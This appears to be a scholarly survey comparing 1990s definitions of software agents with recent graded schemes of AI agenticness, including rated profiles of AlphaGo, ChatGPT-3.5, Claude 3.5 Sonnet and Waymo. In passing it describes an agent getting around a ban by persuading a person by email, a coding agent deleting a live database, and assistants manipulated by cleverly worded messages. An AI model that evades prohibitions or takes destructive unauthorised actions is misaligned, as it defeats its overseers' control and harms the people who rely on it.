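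### Where other agents appear in the schemes

The closest match to social ability is environmental complexity in the OpenAI scheme, because Shavit and colleagues count an environment as more complex if it is "multi-stakeholder". But a system can take many stakeholders into account without interacting with any of them. A program that draws up a school timetable may have to suit teachers, parents and a bus company, and it can do so from a file listing their needs. Conversely, a program that negotiates with a seller's program over one used bicycle shows some social ability in a very simple setting.

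Elsewhere in the white paper, Shavit and colleagues treat contact between agents mainly as a hazard. They warn that failures could spread because agents communicate directly, and that a malicious agent might manipulate someone else's agent. They suggest letting users see the messages their agent exchanges with others and shut down any sub-agents it has started. They also imagine an agent that gets around a ban on some action by emailing a person and persuading them to do it. That would take considerable social skill, which none of the four components measures.

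The 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues describes Cicero, the first AI system to reach human level at Diplomacy, as able to interact with people to achieve goals that require long-term planning. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. A version of Cicero that planned equally well but couldn't negotiate would presumably lose, and none of the paper's dimensions would capture the ability it lacked.

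Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion between agents in their introduction. They also distinguish environments partly by how an agent's actions there affect other actors. But their agentic profiles have no entry for how well an agent deals with those actors. The verdict on social ability is therefore "dropped", although the 2025 AI Agent Index records some communication features of the products it covers.

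### Possible reasons for the omission

None of the three papers explains why it leaves out social ability. Any explanation is therefore an inference, though some are based on what the authors state.

They state, for example, whom the agents act for. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the principal is usually one human or a group of humans. A scheme built around these two parties has no obvious place for a third, although acting for a principal often means dealing with other people. An estate agent has to talk to buyers to be much use to a seller, and the OpenAI cake assistant has to buy its ingredients from someone.

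An account that focuses on a single system can easily leave out social ability, as Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter shows. Wooldridge requires social ability of every intelligent agent, but he leaves the subject to other parts of the book because his chapter is about individual agents in environments that contain no others. The graded schemes also leave it out, but they have no companion chapters that cover it.

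Another possible reason for leaving out social ability is that language models communicate by default. Nearly every product built on one can exchange messages with people or other programs, and Bădică and colleagues describe natural language as a powerful medium for social ability. If every system has this ability, it can't help tell them apart. None of the three schemes gives this reason, and it doesn't fit the systems they cover very well. Of the four that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate, AlphaGo doesn't converse and a Waymo car may ask human staff for help in unusual cases, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can discuss almost anything, so even a crude measure of communication would separate them.

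Communication is also the easier part of social ability. Wooldridge calls social ability trivial in one sense, because millions of computers exchange information every day, but he doesn't think exchanging bits is enough. People have their own goals, so to get their help we may have to work out what they want, negotiate with them, or do something we would otherwise not choose to do, such as paying them.

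*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) describes a similar gap in language models. It argues that fluent language does not by itself produce socially intelligible behaviour, and that most current systems are only weakly grounded in roles, norms and intentions. For example, a purchasing assistant could write faultless emails and still tell the seller the highest price its principal will pay. The spread of language models may explain why nobody needs to ask whether an agent can communicate, but not why a scheme would ignore how well it negotiates.

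The third possible reason applies only to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who derived their dimensions partly from a table of seven definitions. Wooldridge's 1999 chapter gives a general definition of an agent and a stricter one of an intelligent agent. Only the stricter definition mentions social ability, and the table includes only the general one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say why they chose it.

This choice made social ability less visible, but it can't fully explain why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel left it out. They knew of the idea, because they cite the same chapter when they write that some agent research has emphasised social interaction. Two of their other definitions also mention it, one describing simulated characters that notice each other and start conversations, and the other allowing for several agents working together on a problem. They admit that generality isn't explicit in every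 definition but included it anyway, so they could have included social ability too.

The focus on one system and its principal seems the best of these explanations, because it applies to all three schemes. It also fits with how social ability still appears in work on connecting agents to each other. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), for example, lists it among the common defining characteristics of intelligent agents, along with the other three classic properties and strong reasoning.

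### Scripted cooperation

In the position paper *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), La Malfa and colleagues, including Wooldridge, argue that many systems made of several language-model agents lack real social ability. By their standard, a social agent can negotiate with other agents, enlist their help and reason about their goals. They also accuse the newer field of reinventing old work.

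In most of the systems they discuss, developers assign the roles through prompts or extra training. An orchestrator, a central program or model, then decides which agent works next and passes on the results. If one agent writes code and another tests it, the orchestrator sends the code to the tester, and neither agent has to persuade the other. Some systems simply take a majority vote among several models, which requires no interaction between them.

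La Malfa and colleagues trace the problem to training, in which developers mostly teach each model to answer users rather than to deal with other agents. They cite several kinds of evidence:

- In a survey of failures in such systems, 37% came from misalignment between agents or poor coordination.
- In Camel, a system in which two models work on a task together, the models sometimes swapped roles by accident or got stuck in endless exchanges of messages.
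- Language models have done badly on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.
- They found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss agents acting asynchronously, meaning that each agent works at its own pace and messages can arrive at any moment. One list of papers on these systems has more than 1,400 entries.

The failures show that these agents do cooperate, though often badly. Most of the evidence on theory of mind dates from 2023 and 2024, so it concerns older models. It was also disputed at the time, and La Malfa and colleagues cite one 2024 study both as evidence that models struggle and in support of the opposing view. The rarity of asynchronous systems is stronger evidence, because an agent that acts only when an orchestrator gives it a turn has little opportunity to start an exchange with another agent.

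La Malfa and colleagues consider the reply that simple orchestration is enough to coordinate complex work, which may be true but doesn't show that the agents are social. A better reply is that the classic list doesn't specify where an agent's social ability must come from. The weak notion of agency sets no conditions on how a system works inside, and programmers in the 1990s wrote the rules by which their agents dealt with each other. Shoham's welding robot, Calvin, could refuse a request only because somebody had programmed it to handle commitments. If scripting ruled out social ability, few of the agents for which researchers devised the term would have had any.

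Wooldridge's 2026 keynote abstract supports this reply. He writes that the field's original metaphor was a team of experts cooperating on a problem that none of them could solve alone. He describes DeepMind's co-Scientist, a problem-solving system built from several language-model agents, as structured "in exactly the way that was envisaged decades ago". There is also some evidence of unscripted cooperation. Bădică and colleagues report experiments in which groups of language-model agents playing a coordination game developed shared naming conventions through interaction alone.

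Part of the objection still holds, because the agents in these systems often serve a single objective, such as accuracy, and so have nothing to bargain over. In 1990s terms, their designers have guaranteed benevolence by design. Wooldridge's 1999 account of social ability was mainly about getting help from others who can't be assumed to share one's goals, and a team of coding agents with one employer doesn't test that. But this doesn't show that the agents can't negotiate. A researcher could test whether they can by giving two of them opposing principals, such as a landlord and a tenant, and seeing what terms each obtains.

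A graded scheme could record these differences in social ability. At the lowest level, an agent would exchange information. At the next, it would cooperate with agents that share its goal, and at the highest, it would reach agreements with agents whose goals conflict with its own. Many of the systems that La Malfa and colleagues criticise would reach the middle level. Classifying them simply as social or not social would ignore either how little their agents have to negotiate or the fact that they work together.

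The "communication language" in the 1995 definition is also less dated than it looks. Natural language can be expensive for agents and ambiguous. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of "a car is coming", which might be information, a warning or an order. They recommend structured languages such as KQML, a 1990s standard in which each message is marked as, for example, a statement or a request. Wooldridge names two newer standards that are gaining traction: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects them to each other. An agent's score in the three schemes would not directly reflect whether it can use MCP or A2A.

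### Belief and intention as tools of design

Agents could use KQML messages to express their beliefs and commitments, so the older work on social ability relied partly on the mental terms of the strong notion of agency.

The best-known way to build an agent in mental terms is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) wrote that formal theories of rational agents and working programs had developed with little connection between them, and they set out to bring the two together. In Bădică and colleagues' explanation of the model, beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong or incomplete. Desires are the objectives it might pursue. Intentions are commitments to achieve some of those desires, and plans are the sequences of actions for carrying out those intentions.

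Built this way, the 1995 travel assistant might have a belief that the conference starts on Monday, desires to get the researcher there and to keep the cost down, and an intention to propose a particular flight on Sunday. If the airline cancels the flight, the assistant updates its beliefs, drops the intention and looks for another way to satisfy the same desires. If it then proposes a train, an engineer can find out why by looking up the belief that changed.

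This design doesn't require the assistant to experience anything. A belief is a stored item that the program uses to choose its actions. An engineer also doesn't need to decide whether a machine is conscious to check whether it meets Shoham's three conditions for using a mental term.

### What the schemes set aside

All three schemes exclude some kind of mental state from agenticness, but they exclude different things, and each keeps some language about goals.

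| Scheme | What it sets aside | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Consciousness, emotions, subjective experience and moral agency | A system can act "as if" somebody had designed or trained it for an objective |
| Shavit and colleagues | Consciousness, self-motivation and moral patienthood, which means having interests that matter morally | People can model a system as having goals, even if its goal is just to follow instructions |
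| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Any requirement that an agent's mental states be analogous to a human's | An agent can form or pursue goals |

Most of what the schemes set aside was never part of the strong notion of agency. In discussing philosophical work on mental states, Chan and colleagues mention consciousness, emotions and subjective experience, but not belief or intention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that crosses a room without humanlike beliefs about the room. A BDI robot could do the same, since its belief that a door is shut might be a single line of data.

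The schemes also leave out the more modest question of whether a system contains anything that functions as a belief or an intention. Two delivery programs that behave identically would get the same ratings in all three schemes, even if one stores explicit beliefs and commitments and the other is a neural network in which nobody has identified any. The verdict on this part of the strong notion is therefore "dropped".

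The schemes narrow the other part, describing a system in mental terms. They still describe systems as having goals or acting as if they did, but they don't rate what a system believes. A program that only tracks which roads are closed has no obvious goal, but if somebody forgets to update it, it can be useful to say that it believes a closed road is open.

The authors don't explain why they left out belief and intention as well as consciousness. One likely reason is that a scheme based on behaviour can cover systems of any design. Another is that an engineer has no obvious place to look for a belief in a language model. Bădică and colleagues compare language models with older knowledge-based programs, which stored each new fact explicitly, so an engineer could find and correct it. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the same conversation,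 but its underlying knowledge doesn't change, so the fact isn't available to the next user. Retraining can change what the model knows, but it is expensive.

This difficulty is smaller for a whole product than for a bare model, because a product can store beliefs outside the model. In NatBDI, which Bădică and colleagues describe, the beliefs are sentences in ordinary language. Developers write plans in a restricted form of the same language and give each plan a condition for its use. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another then checks whether the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition. For example, the belief "the last train has left" could trigger a plan for when no trains are running. If no plan fits, the system uses behaviour it has learned from rewards. The claim in *Active Inference* that only the weak definition survived is therefore true of the graded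 schemes but too strong for agent engineering.

Belief and intention also help explain mistakes that the schemes treat only as poor performance. The OpenAI assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan might correctly intend to get cheesecake supplies but falsely believe that they are sold only in Japan. Or it might know where to find the supplies but have misread the request as a wish to travel. Its independent execution is equally poor in both cases, but it needs better information in the first and a better understanding of what the user wants in the second.

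Shavit and colleagues return to mental terms when they move from measuring agents to making them safe. They propose giving agents default background preferences, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money", and making them aware of their own uncertainty about what the user wants. They also suggest showing users the agent's written reasoning, which they call its "thought process", partly so that people can notice when it is pursuing the wrong goal. They use mental language much as researchers did in the 1990s, for design and explanation, but the explanations are less dependable. Calvin's commitment was data that the program consulted before it refused a job, but a language model's written reasoning may not play that role, since Shavit and colleagues cite early evidence that models sometimes don't rely on it to reach their answers.

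## Impact, generality and persistence, which appear to be new

The graded schemes contain three features that Wooldridge and Jennings's classic list seems to lack: how much a system can change its surroundings, how many kinds of task it can do, and how well it keeps track of things over time. These features may not be new, because that list was only one of several from the 1990s. Some of the others were longer, and at least two groups of researchers measured agents by degree.

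### Other lists from the 1990s

Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, listed the qualities researchers had proposed as desirable in an agent. The first is autonomy. An autonomous agent accepts high-level goals, chooses its actions instead of following a script, starts work when it senses a change, and can question or refuse a request. Autonomy here therefore includes initiative, which is a separate property on the classic list. The remaining qualities are temporal continuity, communication, adaptation, mobility and "character", meaning a believable personality. Etzioni and Weld wrote that no single agent yet had them all.

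A year later, Hyacinth Nwana of BT, the British telephone company, published a survey called *Software Agents*, the same title as Genesereth and Ketchpel's 1994 article. Nwana treated autonomy, learning and cooperation as primary attributes and many others as secondary, including versatility, temporal continuity, and whether people can trust an agent enough to risk delegating tasks to it. Nwana wrote that agents exist in "a truly multi-dimensional space" but reduced it to seven types, deliberately giving up some accuracy for clarity.

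IBM (1996) kept the dimensions and graded agents on three of them. Agency was the "degree of autonomy and authority vested in the agent", intelligence was the degree of reasoning and learned behaviour, and mobility was the degree of movement. Each scale had steps. The steps for agency were working in the background, representing the user, and then interacting with data, applications, services and finally other agents. IBM's diagram also marked a cut-off, the "Threshold of Intelligent Agency". The three graded schemes since 2023 have no dimension for interacting with other agents, which was IBM's highest step of agency.

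| List | Main entries | Closest to impact | Closest to generality | Closest to persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin | Successful, capable, perceptive, reactive, reflexive | Capable, meaning that the agent has the means of acting that its task needs | None | None |
| Etzioni and Weld | Autonomy, temporal continuity, character, communication, adaptation, mobility | Mobility, in part | None | Temporal continuity |
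| Franklin and Graesser | Nine features, mostly the same as Etzioni and Weld's | A passing suggestion to classify agents by the effectiveness of their actions | None | Temporal continuity |
| Nwana | Autonomy, learning, cooperation | None | Versatility | Temporal continuity |
| IBM | Agency, intelligence, mobility | Authority, and what the agent can interact with | None | None |

Goodwin had already explained in 1993 how to turn yes-or-no properties into degrees. At first he counts an agent as either successful at a task or not. He then gives each possible outcome a value, so that a late delivery can be worth something, though less than a prompt one. Finally, he adds the probability of each starting situation, which makes it possible to calculate how well the agent should do on average:

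expected success = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, and *u*(*s*) is the value of what the agent achieves from there. Suppose a prompt delivery is worth 1, a late one 0.5 and a failed one 0. One robot takes the lift, so it is prompt when the lift works and fails when it doesn't. Another uses a ramp and is always late. Without probabilities, neither robot ranks above the other, because each does better in one situation. If the lift works 80% of the time, the first robot scores 0.8 and the second 0.5. If it works only 40% of the time, the first scores 0.4 and the second ranks higher, still at 0.5.

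Goodwin's numbers measure how well an agent does a particular task, whereas IBM's first scale measures how much agency it has. IBM's scheme is therefore the closer precedent for agenticness, and rating agents by degree on several dimensions dates back to at least 1996.

### How much a system can change

In the 2023 scheme, directness of impact concerns whether a human stands between a system's action and its effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy also covers how large the effects are and where they occur. They grade impact in four steps:

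- Observation only: the agent can watch its environment but not change it.
- Constrained impact, which they also call minor: the agent has few actions or small effects, usually local and temporary.
- Intermediate impact: it can make substantial and lasting changes to several parts of the environment.
- Comprehensive impact: it can reshape the environment in many respects and approaches full control.

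They also rank three types of environment by how much events there matter to people. A simulated environment is a closed space, such as a game, that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through humans, who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on tangible objects without human help, and nobody can simply reset the results. A system's efficacy level depends on both rankings.

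| Environment | No impact (observation only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The table follows a simple rule, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't state it. Number the impact levels from 1 for constrained to 3 for comprehensive, and the environments from 1 for simulated to 3 for physical. For any system that can act:

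efficacy level = impact rank + environment rank − 1

A chatbot with constrained impact in a mediated environment gets 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, the level they give ChatGPT-3.5. A self-driving car with intermediate impact in a physical environment gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, the level they give Waymo's. The rule doesn't work for observers, which have an impact rank of 0. An observer in the physical world would get 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, but a system that can't change anything should be at 0 in any environment.

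One step up in impact therefore counts as much as one step up in environment. A system with complete control of a flight simulator is rated E.3, and so is a toy robot that can only nudge wooden blocks around a table. The robot also ranks above ChatGPT-3.5, although people may make serious decisions on a chatbot's advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels only as initial guidance and accept that the weights may need adjusting. They also suggest adding the scale of an agent's impact and how reversible it is.

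A bigger problem is that some actions don't fit any of the three environments. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live customer database. The environment isn't simulated, because real customers depend on the records. It isn't mediated, because the command takes effect without a human. "Physical" means tangible objects in material spaces, which fits customer records poorly. If the damage counts as intermediate impact, the agent could be rated E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which environment the rater chooses.

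Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of high efficacy, a program that executes trades worth millions of dollars, has the same problem. So does Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools enabled, which they rate E.3 because it acts mainly in a mediated environment. They add that it can shape the world more directly by calling other programs.

Direct digital action was already familiar in 1995. Etzioni and Weld were building the Internet Softbot, a program that worked out which computer commands would satisfy a user's request and then issued them. It could compress the files in an archive or make everything in a shared directory readable to a group, without a human carrying out the commands. IBM ranked this sort of access in steps, from data to applications to services.

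A rater can avoid the problem by asking the questions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to distinguish the three types of environment: whether changes persist, whether people can reverse them, and how they affect others. If the company copied its database an hour ago, the deletion is a nuisance. Without a copy, the loss is permanent and may affect every customer, so the physical row is the best guide.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as a finer measure of impact. Empowerment is an agent's capacity to influence what its own sensors will detect later. On a scale from 0 to 1, they classify impact as constrained if it is above 0 but below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive above 0.67. Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition similarly required that an agent's actions affect what it senses in future, but as a yes-or-no test. Empowerment can miss important effects, however.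 An agent that can send emails but never receives any information in return could do great harm without changing anything it will later sense.

The classic list has no equivalent for any of this grading. A control program moved from a model railway to a real one could keep the same autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness while its impact grew enormously. A timer that opens the gates of a dam every morning has a large physical effect but no social ability or reactivity.

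Researchers in the 1990s did think about impact. Etzioni and Weld saw no need for the Softbot to be mobile, because its commands could already reach other machines. Mobility was evidently valuable partly because it extended what an agent could affect, which efficacy now measures more directly. The agent researcher Pattie Maes also raised impact as a concern, though not as a way to classify agents. In a 1995 *Wired* quote included in Elon University's collection of predictions, she said people would question who was responsible for an agent's actions, such as buying something its user didn't want.

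IBM came closest by including authority in its definition of agency. Authority is what an agent is permitted to do, while efficacy is what it is able to do. An assistant with a password that lets it move its principal's money, but permission only to check the balance, would have little authority and a good deal of efficacy. The idea of authority has since returned in a 2024 proposal, described by Bent, to rate "agentiality", the degree to which a user has actually authorised a system to represent them, separately from how capable an agent it is.

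Compared with the classic list, efficacy counts as "added", apart from perception, which was part of reactivity.

### How many kinds of task a system can do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for generality also has six levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0, null value | It can't do a task in any domain, or the scale doesn't apply | None given |
| G.1, single speciality | It masters one task but can't transfer the skill even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
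| G.2, task domain mastery | It masters a set of closely related tasks | A Waymo car |
| G.3, multiple domains | It works successfully in domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4, majority of domains | It works successfully in most domains of human cognitive work | None given |
| G.5, fully general | It can do every human cognitive task | None given |

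The generality scale combines breadth with skill. A system that did fifty kinds of office work badly would have no obvious level, because even G.1 requires mastery. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on a definition by Morris and colleagues, in which generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set standard. But Morris and colleagues grade skill separately, with thresholds such as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. They can therefore rate AlphaGo as both narrow and highly skilled, while a G.1 rating indicates only that it is narrow.

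The upper levels depend on how a rater counts domains. A rater could treat law as one domain or split it into contract, tax and family law, and the choice affects what counts as a majority. These levels also cover only cognitive work, so a robot that learned to lay bricks, mend clothes and prune trees might get little credit. The middle of the scale is also coarse, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level even though only Claude could operate a computer.

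Generality isn't on the classic list, and a program that only sorts mail could have all four classic properties. Some people in the 1990s treated narrowness as a sign of agency. In 1994, three researchers at Apple defined an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose", and used that purpose to distinguish agents from large applications with many functions. Franklin and Graesser, who quote the definition, suspected that a specific purpose wasn't essential. Each new kind of task would make a general assistant look less like an agent under the Apple definition, but could raise its rating under the 2025 scheme.

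Nwana's versatility is the nearest match to generality. He asks whether an agent has many goals or engages in a variety of tasks, and generality corresponds only to the second criterion. An assistant arranging forty separate flights is versatile by the first criterion because it has many goals, but all its work is of one kind.

Today's authors disagree about whether generality is part of agenticness. Shavit and colleagues separate the two in principle but still count a system as more agentic if it can achieve a wider range of goals. One way to reconcile these positions is to distinguish what a system knows from what it can get done. A chatbot that could explain plumbing, tax and chess would have general capabilities, but it could achieve few goals in the world until someone gave it tools. The distinction fits Shavit and colleagues' remark that generality may "unlock" the ability to act as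 an agent, but not their example of goal complexity, a system that only answers questions about programming and law.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do make generality a dimension. Their example of complete generality is AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has perceived so far, gives more weight to simpler explanations, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It is general because it would do well across all computable environments, but no computer could run it. If generality is defined by the range of environments, it is also hard to keep out of the OpenAI scheme, which counts success in more environments as environmental complexity.

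The case against treating generality as a dimension of agenticness seems stronger. Suppose a company puts a mail sorter, a chess program and a heating controller into one product with a single menu. The product can do more kinds of tasks than any of its parts, but nothing in it has become more like an agent.

Unlike the bundle, a truly general agent can combine its abilities, for example by applying tax knowledge while planning a move abroad. But goal complexity and adaptability already cover this, because the agent is handling a harder goal or an unfamiliar situation. Generality is still worth recording, whether or not it makes something more of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a general agent may spread risks from one area to another or behave unexpectedly in a setting nobody anticipated.

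Generality therefore counts as "added" relative to the classic list, and as "narrowed" relative to Nwana's versatility.

### Bent's requirements and dimensions

None of the three main graded schemes lists persistence separately, but Bent does, under the name temporal coherence. Bent also sets three conditions for being an agent at all. A system's effect on its environment must be lasting as well as measurable. Its goal-directed behaviour must involve planning and carrying out several steps, and its goals must adapt to circumstances. Its picture of the environment, which Bent calls state awareness, must carry over from one interaction to the next. According to Bent, simple chatbots fail all three conditions, while a language model with tools may meet them, depending on how developers have built the system around it.

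Systems that qualify can be at the threshold, intermediate or advanced level on each of five dimensions. Bent illustrates these levels with practical examples.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A factory arm picks up parts from fixed places | A delivery robot finds its way round obstacles | A household robot chooses and combines utensils to cook |
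| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock system rearranges a section of a warehouse as supplies change | A project assistant weighs a deadline against the team's workload | A teaching system sets abstract goals, such as critical thinking, and revises them |
| Temporal coherence | A smart home remembers recent settings | A personal assistant keeps track of tasks across conversations | A research system uses failed attempts from months ago to design an experiment |
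| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier updates itself in periodic training sessions | A quality-control system adjusts to new versions of a product | A traffic system applies what it learned in one district to another |
| Autonomy | A trading system stops when it meets a known error | A drone diagnoses a fault and chooses a way to recover | A factory controller works out a response to a new combination of failures |

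The first three dimensions extend the three conditions, but autonomy and learning have no corresponding condition. Most researchers in the 1990s thought autonomy central to agency, yet in Bent's scheme it only affects how agentic an agent is.

Bent's treatment of learning is less consistent. She counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though it can't improve with experience, but excludes static expert systems, older programs that give advice from a fixed store of rules, partly because they don't learn. If agents don't have to learn, expert systems can't be excluded for not learning, although they may still fail to qualify because they don't act on their surroundings. The learning scale also needs a zero level, because even its threshold level requires some updating of the system's parameters, which Bent's description of the vacuum cleaner seems to rule out.

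### Remembering and staying switched on

Bent defines temporal coherence as the ability to maintain consistent operation over time through state awareness and memory. The system must keep updating what it remembers and combine it with new information, so a store of facts isn't enough. She adds this dimension to those in the OpenAI scheme, which includes long time horizons only as part of environmental complexity.

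The name "persistence" closely resembles "temporal continuity", which appears on three of the 1990s lists. Etzioni and Weld defined a temporally continuous agent as a continuously running process, not a "one-shot" computation that turns one input into one output and ends. Franklin and Graesser required temporal continuity of every agent, which is partly why they excluded payroll programs.

A system can have temporal continuity without temporal coherence, or the reverse. A simple thermostat may run for twenty years, but it has almost no temporal coherence because it keeps no record of the previous day. Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on a language model, is the opposite case. Bent rates the characters as intermediate to advanced in temporal coherence because they record their experiences and retrieve the relevant ones when making decisions. If researchers paused the simulation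 overnight, the characters would stop running but keep their memories.

Many assistants built on language models resemble the paused town. Each call to the model takes in text and returns text once, and the product may do nothing between messages, though it can still load last month's notes when the next message arrives. The waiting would count against such a product on Franklin and Graesser's test. A coding agent that runs for hours and determines for itself when it is finished comes much closer to passing. The result depends on the period the rater considers.

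Etzioni and Weld's Softbot had both features to some extent. In principle it ran continuously, but it rarely lasted more than a few days without a reboot. It also had a database of everything it had observed, which it used in a way that closely fits Bent's definition. After consulting an airline reservation system, the Softbot could infer that its database contained the price of every flight between two cities. If the user then asked for only United Airlines flights, it didn't need to search again. If it learned that fares had risen by an unknown amount, it withdrew the conclusion and gathered more information.

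The Softbot's designers therefore had a working version of this kind of memory in 1995, but they described it as part of the program's architecture and didn't include it in their list of agent qualities. Franklin and Graesser came slightly closer to making it a dimension when they suggested that one could classify agents by how much internal state they have, but they didn't develop the idea. The classic list also mentions internal state, but it only requires an agent to have some control over it, and a program with very little memory could meet that requirement.

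*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir's 2026 review of 21 works, describes temporal coherence as recently coined by Bent. In its table of attributes, 16 of the works discuss goal complexity and 15 discuss autonomy, but only Bent's discusses temporal coherence. Raji and Bashir searched only literature from 2020 to 2025, so they could not have found the 1990s lists. They also excluded 552 papers on physical devices such as self-driving cars and drones, and 33 works that lacked peer review. Even in the remaining literature, they note, other authors discuss memory under different names. Bent may well have introduced the phrase to this field, but the review is not good evidence that the idea is new.

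Memory and continuous operation have different practical consequences. Raji and Bashir point out that an agent with a long memory raises privacy questions, such as how long it may store personal data and whether people can have the data erased. A thermostat that never switches off doesn't raise these questions, but it can respond to a cold night without waiting for a request. An assistant that runs only when someone types can't do that, even if it keeps excellent notes.

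Temporal coherence counts as "added" relative to the classic list and is not a new name for temporal continuity. Temporal continuity counts as "dropped" because neither the three main schemes nor Bent's has a dimension for whether a system keeps running. The closest thing in recent work is Presgraves's separate score for what a system does when idle.

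## Scoring the same systems both ways

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published their scheme in 2025 with agentic profiles of four systems: AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, ChatGPT-3.5 from 2022, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and Waymo's car as it was when they wrote. All four profiles are out of date by late 2026, but they are still the best illustration of how the scales work, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scales, did the scoring themselves and gave their reasons.

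| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add the levels up, so the last column isn't theirs.

Some of the ratings are debatable. AlphaGo gets A.3 because it chooses its moves without oversight, while people start and end its games, fix technical problems and make sure it follows tournament procedure. But A.3 is for systems that need their principal's input on critical decisions, and nobody helps AlphaGo make critical decisions in Go. A.4 or A.5 would fit better if its job is to play Go, though even A.3 seems too high if its job is to take part in a tournament.

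### Ranking the four profiles

One profile clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Four systems make six pairs, and three of the pairs have a clear order:

- Claude ranks above AlphaGo. They tie on autonomy, and Claude is higher on the rest.
- Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5. They tie on generality, and Claude is higher on the rest.
- Waymo ranks above AlphaGo on every dimension.

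The other three pairs have no clear order. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less of everything else. Waymo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. Waymo also has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, ties with it on goal complexity, and is less general.

Adding the levels gives every pair an order, but the order can depend on how much each dimension counts. If *w* stands for the weight of a dimension, the gap between Waymo and Claude is:

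Waymo's score − Claude's score = *w*(autonomy) + *w*(efficacy) − *w*(generality)

With equal weights, Waymo leads Claude by 14 to 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16. If it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. The order of the other two unranked pairs is much less sensitive to the weights. ChatGPT-3.5 overtakes Waymo only if generality counts more than five times as much as each of the other dimensions, and AlphaGo overtakes ChatGPT-3.5 only if autonomy counts more than four times as much.

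Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the levels only rank systems. Someone could reasonably think that the step from working in one field (G.2) to working in several (G.3) is bigger than the step from A.3 to A.4. Giving one step more weight can change the totals but not the three clear rankings, which depend only on the order of the levels.

Most of the uncertainty comes from generality. Without it, five of the six pairs of systems have a clear order. Waymo's car ranks first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet second, with AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 below them in no clear order. Whether Waymo's car is more agentic than Claude therefore depends on whether generality is part of agenticness, which is doubtful.

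### Four more systems on the classic list

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't score their systems on the classic list, so their published profiles don't show how the old and new terms compare. The four systems below are scored on both lists. One is a real program that agent researchers discussed in the 1990s, and the others are composites of ordinary products.

- The mail alert is xbiff, one of Wooldridge's examples of an agent, which shows with an icon whether there is unread mail.
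- The chat assistant, from late 2026, answers questions and can search the web. It can't change anything outside the conversation, and it does nothing between messages.
- The coding agent, also from late 2026, starts from a report of a software fault. It reads and edits files and runs tests, for hours if necessary, without asking permission for each step. A programmer then decides whether to accept the changes.
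- The business agent starts whenever a customer emails a shop. It looks up the order, updates the customer's record, replies, and can refund up to £50. It asks the delivery firm's agent about missing parcels through A2A, the standard for messages between agents, and it passes unusual cases to staff.

The author made all the ratings of these four systems, and no second rater has checked them. The table splits each classic property into its two conditions.

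| Condition | Mail alert | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Business agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without intervention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controls its own actions and state | Barely | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Interacts with other agents | No | No, only with people | No, only with people | Yes |
| Uses an agent communication language | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perceives its environment | Yes | Only messages and search results | Yes | Yes |
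| Responds in good time to changes | Yes | No | Only during a task | Yes |
| Pursues goals | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the initiative | Only on a fixed trigger | No | No | Only on a fixed trigger |

None of the four systems fully meets every condition. The business agent comes closest, with doubts only about control and initiative. The three modern systems get "partly" for control because they can decline some requests, but a cleverly worded message may still get them to do things they should refuse. The mail alert receives no requests that it could refuse. Other programs don't normally alter its state, but it always responds to that state in the same way.

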